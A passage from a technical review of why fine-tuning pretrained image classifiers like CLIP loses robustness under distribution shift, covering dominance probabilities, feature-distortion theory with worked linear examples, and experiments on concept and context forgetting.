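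Pretraining data can contain information about Δ, in which case θ·Δ can be well above zero and the classifier sits above the line. Miller and colleagues' analysis ends there, but a small calculation extends the idea to fine-tuning. We can set a = 0.7, keep the other values, and start with a pretrained classifier that has θ·Δ = 0.5. Fine-tuning turns θ towards μ, the best direction for the target data, and θ·Δ drops to about zero.

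| | In-distribution accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 80.0% | 79.9% | +7.7 points |
| Fine-tuned, large gain | 90.0% | 81.5% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned, small gain | 85.0% | 76.6% | 0 |

The classifier loses the same useful direction in both cases, but shifted accuracy rises in one and falls in the other. The result depends on how much the classifier gains from fine-tuning to offset that loss. This is consistent with results for CLIP, which fine-tuning helps on satellite images, where it starts out weak, and can hurt on paintings and sketches, where it starts out strong. The calculation is only an illustration, because real images do not form two round clouds, and it assumes without explanation that fine-tuning removes the useful direction.

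### Dominance probability

In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) give another explanation of the line, based on which images a model gets right. Researchers can check this explanation on real models. It builds on the finding that image classifiers make surprisingly similar predictions. Mania and Sra measure the similarity of two models by their dominance probability, the share of images that the less accurate model gets right and the more accurate model gets wrong.

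A better ImageNet model mostly gets the same images right as a weaker one, plus some more. Mania and Sra measured this with the dominance probability, which is the probability that the weaker model classifies an image correctly and the better one doesn't. For two models with 60% and 70% accuracy, it would be 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 if their mistakes were independent, and 0 if the better model got every image right that the weaker one did. Across every pair among 66 ImageNet models, it was always below 0.09, and for 76% of the pairs it was below 0.05.

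Three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% and dominance probabilities of 0 illustrate why this produces a line. The images fall into bands of difficulty. All three models get the easiest 60% right, only the two better models get the next 10%, only the best gets the 10% after that, and none gets the rest. A shifted test set contains these bands in different proportions. If the second band shrinks to 8% of the images, the 70% model's lead over the 60% model shrinks to 8 points. If the third band shrinks by a similar factor, so does the 80% model's lead over the 70% model, and the three models stay close to a line.

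The argument therefore requires that dominance probabilities be low and that the shift not change the sizes of the bands by very different factors. Mania and Sra estimated that the size of each band changed by a factor between 0.69 and 1.38 from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, give or take less than one percentage point. They proved that, for a shift of that size, the middle one of three perfectly ordered models can be at most 5.5 points off the line through the other two.

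Neither condition is enough alone. If the models make mistakes independently, a shift within the same limits could change their accuracies from 60%, 70% and 80% to 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, putting the middle model 16 points off the line. If the models are perfectly ordered but the shift is larger, the same starting accuracies could become 50%, 90% and 90%.

The two conditions together keep models near a line, so a model far from the line must violate at least one of them. Mania and Sra guessed that CLIP was robust because its predictions differed from those of earlier models, but they left testing this to others.

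### How pretrained models break the pattern

Andreassen and colleagues ran that test by comparing a testbed of standard ImageNet models with four others: zero-shot CLIP, CLIP after linear probing, a BiT model at its peak of effective robustness, and the same BiT model at the end of training. The condition on the shift still held with these four added, as 99.8% of the groups of images stayed within Mania and Sra's limits. However, zero-shot CLIP and the BiT model at its peak had higher dominance probabilities than any of the testbed models. By the end of training, the BiT model's values resembled the testbed's.

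An unusual pattern of mistakes does not guarantee robustness. Probed CLIP had almost no effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, but its dominance probabilities were still above the testbed's. They were also slightly higher on average than those of the finished BiT model, which had about one point of effective robustness left. This is consistent with the proof, which shows that similar models must lie near a line but does not rule out that dissimilar ones can too.

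Every testbed model misclassified the same 4.8% of ImageNet test images. The BiT model at its peak got 10% of them right, and zero-shot CLIP about 8%. The BiT model's 237 correct images were spread over 198 classes, with at most three in any one class. The researchers looked through all 237 and found no pattern.

These images make up only about half a percent of the test set, so they contribute little to accuracy, but they rule out random mixing as the explanation for the pretrained models' effective robustness. Andreassen and colleagues note that choosing at random, for each image, between the answers of a weak model and a strong one produces positive effective robustness. For example, if two models on the baseline line have ImageNet accuracies of 10% and 90%, choosing between them with a fair coin gives 50% on ImageNet and 44.9% on ImageNet-V2, which is 6.9 points above the line. The mixture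 would also have high dominance probabilities, because many of its mistakes are random. But the pretrained models correctly classify some images that every testbed model gets wrong, which no mixture of testbed models could do, so they must have learned something that the testbed models lack.

Researchers have measured the differences in predictions and the BiT model's return to ordinary predictions by the end of training, but the explanation for them is still a hypothesis. Andreassen and colleagues suggest that standard models all rank images by difficulty in the same way, and that a model pretrained on broader data ranks them differently because it has seen images unlike those in the target dataset. Fine-tuning would then replace the model's own ranking with the standard one. No experiment has yet isolated that step, and Mania and Sra say they do not know why standard models are so similar.

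### Failed attempts to keep effective robustness

If a model loses robustness because it forgets what it learned in pretraining, mixing pretraining images into the fine-tuning data should help. Andreassen and colleagues tested this method, called a replay buffer. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with one head for each dataset, and used 1, 10 or 100 batches of ImageNet images for every batch of CIFAR-10.

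Without replay, the network's ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39% by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. Replay prevented most of this forgetting, leaving ImageNet accuracy at 63%, but effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1 still disappeared.

So a network can stay good at its old task and still lose its robustness advantage on the new one. This counts against the simplest version of the forgetting explanation, in which accuracy on the pretraining task and robustness fall together. It does not rule out forgetting, because the experiment used a small network and a shifted test set that closely copies the target data. Accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes also may not depend on whatever made the network robust on CIFAR-10.1.

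Another possible cause was the new, untrained head. The team matched CIFAR-10's classes to ImageNet's so that a BiT model could keep its pretrained head. They tried training that head on CIFAR-10 alone, with replayed ImageNet images added, and with a penalty for moving away from its pretrained weights. None of these preserved effective robustness at high accuracy. A weak penalty did not improve effective robustness and slightly lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a strong penalty kept the model from learning CIFAR-10 well.

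Training on hard images had raised effective robustness, so the team also tried gradually removing the easy ones until only 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 images remained in the last epoch. This had no visible effect. Switching an accurate model to hard images late in training did raise its effective robustness but lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy. Stopping training when effective robustness peaks also gives up some accuracy, because the model has not yet reached its best in-distribution accuracy.

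### Why validation accuracy cannot choose between runs

For models trained from scratch, it makes sense to pick the run with the best in-distribution validation accuracy. When accuracy on shifted data is plotted against accuracy on the target data, the runs lie near one rising line, so the run that does best on the target data usually does best on shifted data too. Fine-tuning runs that start from a robust model do not share such a line, so validation accuracy does not reliably identify the run that does best on shifted data.

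Sometimes validation accuracy can't distinguish between the runs. The two learning rates used to fine-tune CLIP gave accuracies that differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by up to 8 points under shift. With 10,000 validation images, the standard error of an accuracy near 81% is about 0.4 points, so a difference of 0.3 could easily be chance. More validation images would measure that difference more precisely, but they wouldn't measure the difference under shift, because they come from the target distribution.

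At other times, choosing a run by validation accuracy selects the less robust model. Across the wider range of learning rates, accuracy rose on ImageNet but fell by a larger amount under shift. A larger validation set would only make someone comparing the two ends of that range by ImageNet accuracy more confident in choosing the less robust model. Wortsman and colleagues also varied the number of epochs, and later repeated the experiments with stronger data augmentation, which gave similar trends.

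Longer training can harm a model without lowering its target accuracy. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) tested CLIP throughout fine-tuning on classes missing from the training data. In later epochs, accuracy on the training classes hardly changed while accuracy on the unseen classes declined. New classes are a different test from new kinds of image, but here too the decline could not be detected from accuracy on the target data.

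Andreassen and colleagues found that the rise and fall of effective robustness hardly depended on the learning rate, which seems to contradict the learning-rate result. But they tested this on CIFAR-10.1, a close replica of CIFAR-10, and compared models at equal in-distribution accuracy. Wortsman and colleagues averaged over five shifts, only one of which is a replica. The three published runs of CLIP ViT-B/16 likewise score nearly the same on ImageNet-V2, a replica of ImageNet, but very differently on ImageNet-R. Testing on a replica can show that a model has lost its advantage over ordinary classifiers, but it poorly predicts which fine-tuning recipe will lower accuracy most on sketches or paintings.

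## Does fine-tuning distort the pretrained features?

Kumar and colleagues proposed an explanation, called feature distortion, that much later work builds on. Full fine-tuning changes a model's features in the directions present in the fine-tuning data and leaves them unchanged in other directions. The same head then has to work with both, although it has learned to fit only the changed features. They proved that this happens in a simple linear model, and their measurements on real networks mostly agree with the theory. The theory accounts well for the poor results of full fine-tuning from a random head, but less well for CLIP, which loses robustness even when fine-tuning starts from a good head.

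### A linear model of fine-tuning

The model is f(x) = vᵀBx. The input x is a list of d numbers, and the k × d matrix B, which represents the image encoder, turns it into k features. The head v combines the features into a single number rather than a set of class scores, which keeps the mathematics manageable.

Training lowers the total squared error on the training inputs x₁, …, xₙ. If rᵢ is the prediction for example i minus its label, gradient descent with very small steps changes the two layers at the rates

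dB/dt = −2 Σ rᵢ v xᵢᵀ and dv/dt = −2 Σ rᵢ B xᵢ.

Every term in the update to B contains a training input xᵢ. If an input u is perpendicular to all the training inputs, so that xᵢᵀu = 0 for every i, then multiplying the update by u gives zero, so the features Bu keep their pretrained values however long training lasts. Training does change the features of the training inputs, and it can change the prediction for u because it changes the head.

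The update to the head v also depends on the feature extractor B, and the update to B depends on v. The matrix vvᵀ − BBᵀ stays constant throughout training, so the head can't grow to fit the training data while the features stay fixed.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the correct answer is x₁ + x₂, so the true weights are (1, 1). The model has one feature, and pretraining has found exactly the right direction for it, B = (0.707, 0.707). The head v is a single number that starts at 0. The only training input is (1, 0), with label 1, and the shifted input is (0, 1), whose correct answer is also 1.

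Linear probing keeps B fixed and raises v until 0.707v = 1, which gives v = 1.414. The probed model predicts 1 for both the training input and the shifted input.

Full fine-tuning changes v and also b₁, the first entry of B. The second entry stays at 0.707 because the training input is zero there. Since v² − b₁² stays constant, we can find the end of training without simulating it:

1. At the start, v² − b₁² = 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.
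2. At the end, the model fits the training input, so v · b₁ = 1.
3. The positive solution of the two equations is v = 0.884 and b₁ = 1.132.
4. The prediction for the shifted input is 0.884 × 0.707 = 0.62.

Fine-tuning fits the training input partly by enlarging b₁, so the head v stops growing before it is large enough to fit the shifted input. No value of v can now fit both inputs, because the training input (1, 0) needs v = 0.884 and the shifted input (0, 1) needs v = 1.414.

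Stopping earlier makes the shifted prediction worse.

| Head v | b₁ | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.707 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.322 | 0.777 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 0.556 | 0.899 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 0.735 | 1.020 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 0.884 | 1.132 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

The correct model needs v = 1.414 and b₁ = 0.707, which makes v² − b₁² equal to 1.5. A run that starts with v² − b₁² = −0.5 never reaches that model.

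The shifted prediction depends heavily on the starting head. Full fine-tuning ends with a prediction of 0.80 from v = 1 and 0.89 from v = 1.2. The probed head, v = 1.414, leaves no training error, so fine-tuning changes nothing and the prediction stays at 1. This is why LP-FT probes before fine-tuning.

Even in this simple model, full fine-tuning can be the better choice if the pretrained features are poor. If pretraining had instead produced B = (0.28, 0.96), which responds only weakly to the training input, probing would have to raise v to 3.57. It would then predict 3.43 for the shifted input, while full fine-tuning from zero would predict 0.94.

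### The theorem

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for any number of features. At every time t during fine-tuning, the mean squared error L(t) on shifted data satisfies

√L(t) ≥ √σ_min(Σ) · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w*‖) / (1 + ‖w*‖)² − ε ].

No matter when fine-tuning stops, the error under distribution shift stays at or above a lower bound. This bound is high when the head starts far from the correct one and when the features respond to directions missing from the training data.

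- φ is the head alignment error, defined by φ² = |(v₀ᵀv*)² − (v*ᵀv*)²|, where v₀ is the starting head and v* is the correct one. A zero or random head usually makes it large.
- θ is the largest principal angle, a measure of the angle between two sets of directions: those that the pretrained features respond to and those perpendicular to all the training data. Its cosine is zero if the features respond to some direction that lies entirely within the span of the training data, and the theorem then gives no guarantee.
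- ε is the feature error, an upper limit on the distance between the pretrained features and the ideal ones after the best possible rotation.
- σ_min(Σ) measures how much the shifted data varies in the direction where it varies least.
- k is the number of features, and ‖w*‖ is the length of the true weight vector.

The ε term has a minus sign, even though worse features should mean more error, because the errors from pretraining and fine-tuning could cancel. The team think this is unlikely but could not rule it out.

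In the worked example, φ is 2, cos θ is 0.707, ε is 0 and ‖w*‖ is 1.414. If the shifted data varies by one unit in every direction, the theorem's lower bound on the error is 0.24, while the lowest error that fine-tuning reaches is 0.375. The bound can be much lower with many features, because the formula divides by √k. The theorem guarantees errors only in some directions outside the training data, although the team conjectures that a stronger version holds.

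The proof uses the two facts about the gradient. Fine-tuning doesn't change the features outside the span of the training data, so the model can be accurate there only if its head gets close to v*. But if the head moves far from its starting point, the features of the training inputs change too, and combining these changed features with v* gives wrong answers. So the model makes errors either inside the span of the training data or outside it.

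A small φ does not guarantee a good result. The definition uses squares, so a head of −1.414 in the worked example also has φ = 0, but fine-tuning from it ends with a shifted prediction of −1.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Both layers are linear, the loss is squared error, and the training steps are infinitely small.
- There is no weight decay, which would break the constancy of vvᵀ − BBᵀ.
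- The pretrained features respond to k perpendicular directions, each with unit strength.
- The training data spans fewer than d − k dimensions, and the shifted data varies in every direction. (The worked example strictly needs a third input with weight zero to meet this condition, but adding one changes none of the numbers.)
- The cosine of θ is above zero, which is almost certain if the training directions are random.

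Comparing fine-tuning with linear probing requires further assumptions, mainly that a linear rule generates the labels exactly. Kumar and colleagues then show that as the pretrained features approach perfection, probing's error under distribution shift becomes negligible relative to full fine-tuning's. When the features are slightly wrong, full fine-tuning does better on the training distribution because it can correct them and reach zero error, whereas no head on top of the uncorrected features fits the data exactly. The linear model reproduces the pattern that the team saw in real networks, where full fine-tuning was more accurate in-distribution and less accurate under shift.

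### Tests on real networks

If the theory is right, fine-tuning should move the features of in-distribution images further than those of shifted images. The team measured the distance between each image's features before and after fine-tuning. On Living-17, where the shifted images show new subtypes of familiar animals, the average distance was 0.0188 for in-distribution images and 0.0167 for shifted ones.

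| Dataset | In-distribution movement | Shifted movement | Shifted ÷ in-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 2.08 | 1.60 | 0.77 |
| Entity-30 | 0.0305 | 0.0260 | 0.85 |
| Living-17 | 0.0188 | 0.0167 | 0.89 |
| FMoW | 0.0487 | 0.0562 | 1.15 |

(The DomainNet model was a CLIP network and the others were not, so its distances are on a different scale.)

As the linear model predicts, the in-distribution features moved farther than the shifted ones in three of these four cases, and also on CIFAR-10. But the differences were much smaller than in the linear model, where the features of inputs perpendicular to the training data do not move at all. On Living-17, the shifted features moved 89% as far as the in-distribution ones. Photographs of brown bears have a lot in common with photographs of black bears, so an update that changes the features of one will change those of the other. On FMoW's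 satellite images, the shifted features moved farther, yet full fine-tuning still scored lower than probing on the shifted images. Full fine-tuning can therefore fall behind even when the in-distribution features don't move farther.

Distance is also an indirect measure, because features can move far without causing harm, for example if they all rotate together with the head. In the linear model, the harm comes from a mismatch between changed and unchanged features, which an average distance cannot measure.

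There is stronger evidence that the starting head matters. On Living-17, the features moved much less when fine-tuning began from a head already trained by probing, by 0.0011 in-distribution and 0.0009 under shift. Giving the head a learning rate ten times higher than the other layers should also help, because the features then have less time to change before the head fits. This raised Living-17 accuracy under shift from 77.7% to 80.4%, but probing alone reached 82.2%.

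The linear theory also predicts that when the features are good, no stopping point lets full fine-tuning match probing on shifted data. This prediction held up fairly well. When the team tuned both methods on the shifted data, full fine-tuning still trailed probing on average. It was about five points behind on Entity-30 and four behind on Living-17, but it nearly matched probing on STL (86.0% against 86.5%) and beat it on FMoW (40.2% against 37.1%). A well-chosen stopping point can therefore close the gap on some datasets. FMoW's features may not have been good enough for the theory to apply, since in-distribution accuracy there was only 56.5% even after full fine-tuning.

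Two reversals fit the theory better. The team repeated the Living-17 experiment with a MoCo-v1 checkpoint, which came from an earlier version of the pretraining method they first used and was about ten points less accurate on ImageNet.

| Pretrained model | Method | In-distribution (%) | Shifted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 | Full fine-tuning | 97.1 | 77.8 |
| MoCo-v2 | Linear probing | 96.5 | 82.2 |
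| MoCo-v1 | Full fine-tuning | 96 | 71 |
| MoCo-v1 | Linear probing | 92 | 66 |

The weaker features lowered probing's accuracy on shifted images by 16 points but full fine-tuning's by only about 7, so full fine-tuning was more accurate. As in the example with B = (0.28, 0.96), a model with poor features gains more from changing them than it loses by distorting them.

The other reversal was on CIFAR-10.1, where full fine-tuning had a large lead. CIFAR-10.1 is a close replica of the CIFAR-10 test set and should contain few directions that the training data lacks, so the theory predicts that distortion does little harm there.

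The Living-17 result also held with another pretrained model, a CLIP ResNet-50. Both methods reached 94.7% accuracy in-distribution, but on shifted images full fine-tuning scored 67.3% and probing 78.6%. Changing the features brought no in-distribution gain to offset the 11-point deficit under shift.

Studies outside image classification suggest that models differ in how well they tolerate full fine-tuning. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with a frozen probe on models of brain recordings. Full fine-tuning did worse in 28 of 109 conditions. It lowered the score of one pretrained model, EEGPT, in 19 of 24 conditions and raised that of another, CBraMod, in 19 of 25. The paper attributes the losses to feature distortion from a random head. However, the comparison did not test distribution shift, and lower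 scores alone do not show whether the cause was distortion or ordinary overfitting on small datasets.

### The objection from the zero-shot head

According to the theorem, full fine-tuning does badly because the head is poorly initialized. But when Wortsman and colleagues started from CLIP's zero-shot head, which was already fairly accurate, full fine-tuning still made the model less robust. Kumar and colleagues suggested using the zero-shot head in place of a probed one.

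Both teams fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, so we can estimate how much the starting head might matter. The averages below cover ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, the four shifts that both teams tested.

| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Average of four shifts (%) |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 59.4 |
| Linear probing, Wortsman and colleagues | 58.5 |
| Full fine-tuning from the zero-shot head, Wortsman and colleagues | 54.9 |
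| Full fine-tuning from a random head, Kumar and colleagues | 48.1 |

The run from a random head lost 11.3 points and the run from the zero-shot head lost 4.5, so starting from a good head did not prevent all of the loss. If the head were the only difference between the runs, it would account for about three fifths of the larger loss. But Kumar and colleagues tried learning rates of 10⁻⁴ and above with batches of 128 images, while Wortsman and colleagues used 3·10⁻⁵ with batches of 512, and the two teams cropped their training images differently. The comparison is consistent with a large effect of the head but can't establish its size.

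A zero-shot head is not a perfect head, so φ could still be well above zero. That defence has a difficulty, which becomes clear if we follow the linear model from a zero-shot start. For an input u outside the span of the training data, the features do not change, so the prediction changes by exactly

(v_t − v₀)ᵀB₀u,

where v_t is the head at time t and B₀ is the pretrained B. All of the change comes from the head. If we froze the head and trained only the features, predictions for such inputs would not change at all.

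Suppose the pretrained features in the worked example are instead slightly wrong, B = (0.6, 0.8), and the head starts at 1.25. The model initially predicts 1 for the shifted input, which is correct, and 0.75 for the training input, which is too low. Full fine-tuning corrects the training prediction and raises the shifted one to 1.06. Linear probing raises the shifted prediction to 1.33, because only the head can change. So the linear model can lose robustness from a good starting head, but in this example linear probing does more damage than full fine-tuning, whereas in CLIP full fine-tuning did more. A model with many features might behave differently, but the theorem does not settle this because it gives no upper limit on the error of either method from a zero-shot start.

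Whether linear probing or full fine-tuning does better also varies between models. Wortsman and colleagues tried both on two of Google's models. The table gives average accuracy on the five ImageNet shifts.

| Model | Zero-shot (%) | Linear probing (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 58.1 | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px | 73.4 | 72.6 | 68.6 |
| ALIGN | 74.6 | 73.1 | 75.0 |
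| JFT ViT-H | 65.3 | 67.5 | 69.8 |

For ALIGN and the JFT model, full fine-tuning beat probing on average and on four of the five shifts. Judged by zero-shot accuracy, their features were at least as good as those of the smaller CLIP model, which was tested on the same shifts. Good features and a large shift are therefore not enough to make probing safer when fine-tuning starts from a zero-shot head. Fine-tuning may have done better here partly because the learning rate was lower, at 5·10⁻⁶ for these two models compared with 3·10⁻⁵ for CLIP.

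The learning rate is a separate problem for the theory, which assumes infinitely small steps. Under that assumption, the learning rate determines only how fast the model moves along a fixed path, so runs that differ only in learning rate finish in the same place if trained to the end. In practice, the learning rate strongly affected CLIP's accuracy under distribution shift, even between runs with almost equal ImageNet accuracy. Some of this effect could arise because some runs had moved further along the path than others, but the theorem doesn't predict it.

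Feature distortion also cannot explain the robustness that CLIP loses under linear probing. It could explain at most the additional loss from training the rest of the network too. For the large CLIP model, this additional loss accounts for four of the 4.8 points lost on average across the five shifts, and the theorem covers only the part of it that comes from a badly placed head.

### Extending the theory to deeper networks

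Real image encoders are not linear, and photographs are rarely perpendicular to each other. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, address both limitations with the neural tangent kernel, a tool that approximates a network by how its outputs respond to small changes in its weights. They also use the cross-entropy loss, as most classifiers do. In the notation used earlier for CLIP, where g(x) is the features and W is the head, their result for a short period of training is

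change in g(x) = η Σ K(x, xᵢ) W δᵢ.

Here η is the learning rate, and δᵢ is the label of training example i (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others) minus the model's predicted probabilities. K(x, xᵢ) measures how much a weight update that changes the features of xᵢ also changes those of x.

In a linear network, K is the dot product of x and xᵢ. It is zero when they are perpendicular, so the features of an input perpendicular to every training input never move. In a deep network, K can be any size, so the features of a dog sketch may move a lot or a little when the model trains on photographs of dogs. This could explain why the shifted features in Living-17 did move, but slightly less than the others.

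The formula also shows why a good starting head reduces feature movement without stopping it. A good head makes the errors δᵢ smaller, but the features move as long as the errors are not zero. CLIP's zero-shot head gets nearly a quarter of ImageNet's test images wrong, and even a correct prediction leaves some error unless the model is completely certain. We should therefore expect features to move when fine-tuning starts from a zero-shot head. The formula does not show whether this movement does any harm.

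Tomihari and Sato found that the size of the head's weights, W, matters as well as the head's accuracy. Doubling W doubles the feature change for a given error but quadruples the resulting change in the class scores, so a head with larger weights can correct the scores with smaller changes to the features. Linear probing increases these weights more than full fine-tuning does, which would also help explain why the features change little when fine-tuning follows probing. However, the approximation holds only near the starting weights, and Tomihari and Sato treat fine-tuning as a single epoch, while the CLIP runs lasted ten.

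Trivedi and colleagues (2023) modified LP-FT to counter simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to rely on the simplest patterns that predict the labels. This problem is distinct from distortion, because a network could keep all its pretrained features intact and still learn a head that uses only the simplest of them.

The relative scale of the layers also affects how fine-tuning uses the pretrained features. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita and colleagues (2026) derived exact errors for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own chain of weights. They found that the starting scale of the layers determines which of four regimes applies, and that the regimes differ in how far fine-tuning reuses old features and learns new ones. A smaller scale in the earlier layers allowed fine-tuning to do both, which helped on tasks that needed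 only some of the pretrained features.

The worked example similarly depends on scale. If the pretrained features are ten times larger, with B = (7.07, 7.07), a tiny head can fit the training input, so the features hardly move and the shifted prediction is 1.00. If they are ten times smaller, the shifted prediction is 0.07. Large features preserve the shifted prediction because they make the network behave almost as if it were frozen. This helps here because the features are already perfect, but it would not help on a task that requires them to change. Kumar and colleagues fixed the scale at one, so their theorem does not show this effect.

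*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) casts doubt on the idea that a good head is enough. It studies a network whose hidden units output zero whenever their input is negative. The target function is the sum of m + 1 such units. Pretraining has learned m of them exactly, and fine-tuning has to learn the missing one.

Linear probing gives this network the best head for its current features. The known units should eventually each have a weight of 1, but until the network has learned the missing unit, probing gives them other weights to compensate. Those weights have to be readjusted later, and if all the layers train at the same rate, the readjustment disturbs the features that were already right. Boursier and Flammarion conclude that probing first only delays distortion.

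They checked this in a small simulation with 20 known units, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 training examples. To measure distortion, they kept the fine-tuned hidden layer, refitted the output weights on data from the pretraining task, and recorded the remaining error. This suits the question better than measuring the distance between old and new features, because it shows how much of the old knowledge any head could still recover. Full fine-tuning distorted the features about as much when it started from a probed head as when it didn't. The probed version did well for the first few epochs, but then its test error rose. Training the output layer much faster than the hidden layer caused almost no distortion, and the network still learned the missing unit.

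The simulation suggests a possible answer to the objection from the zero-shot head. CLIP's zero-shot head may suit its existing features, but CLIP may lack some features that would help on ImageNet. Learning those would require a different head, and changing the head could damage the existing features even though the starting head was good. Kumar and colleagues' proof that a probed head prevents distortion does not cover this case, because it assumes perfect pretrained features. But the simulation used random inputs and no shifted test set, so its relevance to CLIP is a conjecture.

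## What else changes inside a fine-tuned model?

According to the feature-distortion account, robustness falls because the features and the head are mismatched. Other researchers think the features lose information, either about concepts unrelated to the target task or about context, such as style and background. Another possibility is that the features are undamaged but the class scores are biased.

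A researcher could distinguish these explanations by training a new linear head on the fine-tuned model's features for some sketches, testing it on the remaining sketches, and repeating this with the zero-shot model's features. If the two new heads are equally accurate, the fine-tuned features kept the information and the old head caused the errors. If the head trained on the fine-tuned features is less accurate, those features have lost information that a linear head could use. If adding a constant to some of the old head's class scores is enough to restore accuracy, the old head doesn't need retraining. The published experiments cover parts of this test, mostly on other datasets.

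### Loss of concepts

In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on one dataset, froze it, and trained a new head on a different dataset. They measured what they call concept forgetting as the drop in accuracy compared with a new head trained on the original features. Zero-shot accuracy would be a poor measure of this because most fine-tuning changes the image encoder but not the text encoder, so the image features can stop matching the text vectors even if a new head could still separate the classes.

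The table shows the average change over the other datasets, in percentage points. Full fine-tuning started from the zero-shot head. The last column shows the change when training also penalized moving the features at several layers away from their original values.

| Fine-tuned on | Full fine-tuning | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | −11.1 | −0.7 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | −8.8 | +1.8 |
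| GTSRB (traffic signs) | −5.9 | +1.1 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | −5.7 | +0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | −1.6 | +1.0 |
| ImageNet | −1.3 | +0.1 |

The penalty hardly affected accuracy on the fine-tuning task, which fell from 97.3% to 97.0% on SVHN and rose slightly on ImageNet. A penalty computed only on satellite images also kept the features of CIFAR photographs and traffic signs close to their original values.

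Concept forgetting does occur, but it doesn't closely track the loss of robustness. It was slight after fine-tuning on ImageNet, the dataset for which the loss of robustness is best documented. A larger model also forgot less about other tasks without being any more robust to shift. After ImageNet fine-tuning, the accuracy of new heads on five unrelated datasets fell by 2.9 points with CLIP ViT-B/16 and 2.3 points with the larger ViT-L/14. *Context-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports that in its runs of the same two models, average accuracy on the five ImageNet shifts fell by 4.8 points for the smaller model and 5.2 for the larger.

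A model can have many concepts in its features without being robust. Crabbé and colleagues found such models among the 39 they compared, and also found that the number of concepts depended on the kind of text a model was trained with. The replay experiment also kept a network good at its old task without preserving its effective robustness.

This evidence doesn't rule out a narrower kind of forgetting. Classifying traffic signs or textures is a different task from recognizing ImageNet's classes in other kinds of pictures, so a model could keep the information required for the first task and still lose what is required to recognize a sketch of a dog.

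### Loss of context

Mao and colleagues looked for a loss of that narrower kind. CLIP's captions can describe the kind of picture as well as its subject, as in "a sketch of a dog". The team used this to build a head that classifies the kind of picture, which they call its context. They wrote captions for every combination of context and class, converted them to text vectors, and averaged over the classes to get one vector for each context. They tested the head on PACS, a dataset of art paintings, cartoons, photos and sketches.

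Zero-shot CLIP identified the correct context for 82.5% of the images. Fine-tuning on class labels reduced this accuracy to 26.7%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The team concluded that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to recognize context, and that this is why it does badly on unusual images.

That argument does not establish that the context information is gone. The context head was made of fixed text vectors, so it would fail if the features still contained the context but no longer matched the text encoder. Fine-tuning keeps adjusting the class head to suit the changing features, but it does not adjust the context head. Training a new head to recognise context from the fine-tuned features would settle whether the information is gone, but the team did not report doing this.

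Losing information about context, such as an image's style, also doesn't necessarily make a model worse at identifying the class. A perfect dog classifier would give the same answer for a photo and a sketch of a dog, so it could discard style altogether. The loss hurts only if the model was using style to interpret the rest of the image.

Mao and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on ImageNet with a penalty for departing from the zero-shot model's context probabilities, which they computed for each training image. After fine-tuning, the model's context accuracy on PACS was 83.5%. Its ImageNet accuracy was 83.3%, compared with 81.2% for full fine-tuning from the zero-shot head, and its average accuracy over the five shifts was 56.9%, compared with 48.7%.

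| CLIP ViT-B/16, runs by Mao and colleagues | Zero-shot (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) | With context penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.9 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.6 | 65.0 | 75.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.3 | 44.9 | 53.0 |
| ObjectNet | 29.8 | 27.4 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 50.1 | 35.3 | 49.5 |

The comparison is well controlled because one team did both runs with the same recipe. But the penalty helped most on ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs. If it worked by preserving awareness of style, we would expect the largest improvements on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. It may instead have helped because a model can't move its features very far without changing its context probabilities.

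Other evidence suggests that image information can survive while its link to text weakens. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026) fine-tuned six CLIP-type models and tested at intervals how well each matched images to descriptions that left out the class name, such as "a bird with" a list of attributes. In the ImageNet runs, this ability peaked before the checkpoint with the best class-name accuracy on the target data in 65 of 72 cases on datasets with different classes, and in 40 of 72 on shifted ImageNet images.

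One closely examined decline occurred in a model fine-tuned on one set of birds and tested on others. Late in training, the images moved closer to their correct descriptions but even closer to wrong ones. The image features alone still separated the birds well, so in terms of the repair test, the information was there but the text vectors were no longer a good way to read it. However, this was a single run that also updated the text encoder, and a control run with the text encoder frozen did not clearly show the same pattern.

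### What a sparse autoencoder finds

A feature vector is hard to interpret because each of its numbers responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Morelli and colleagues trained one on zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16. For an image with features r, it computes

s = TopK(W_e r) and r̃ = W_d s.

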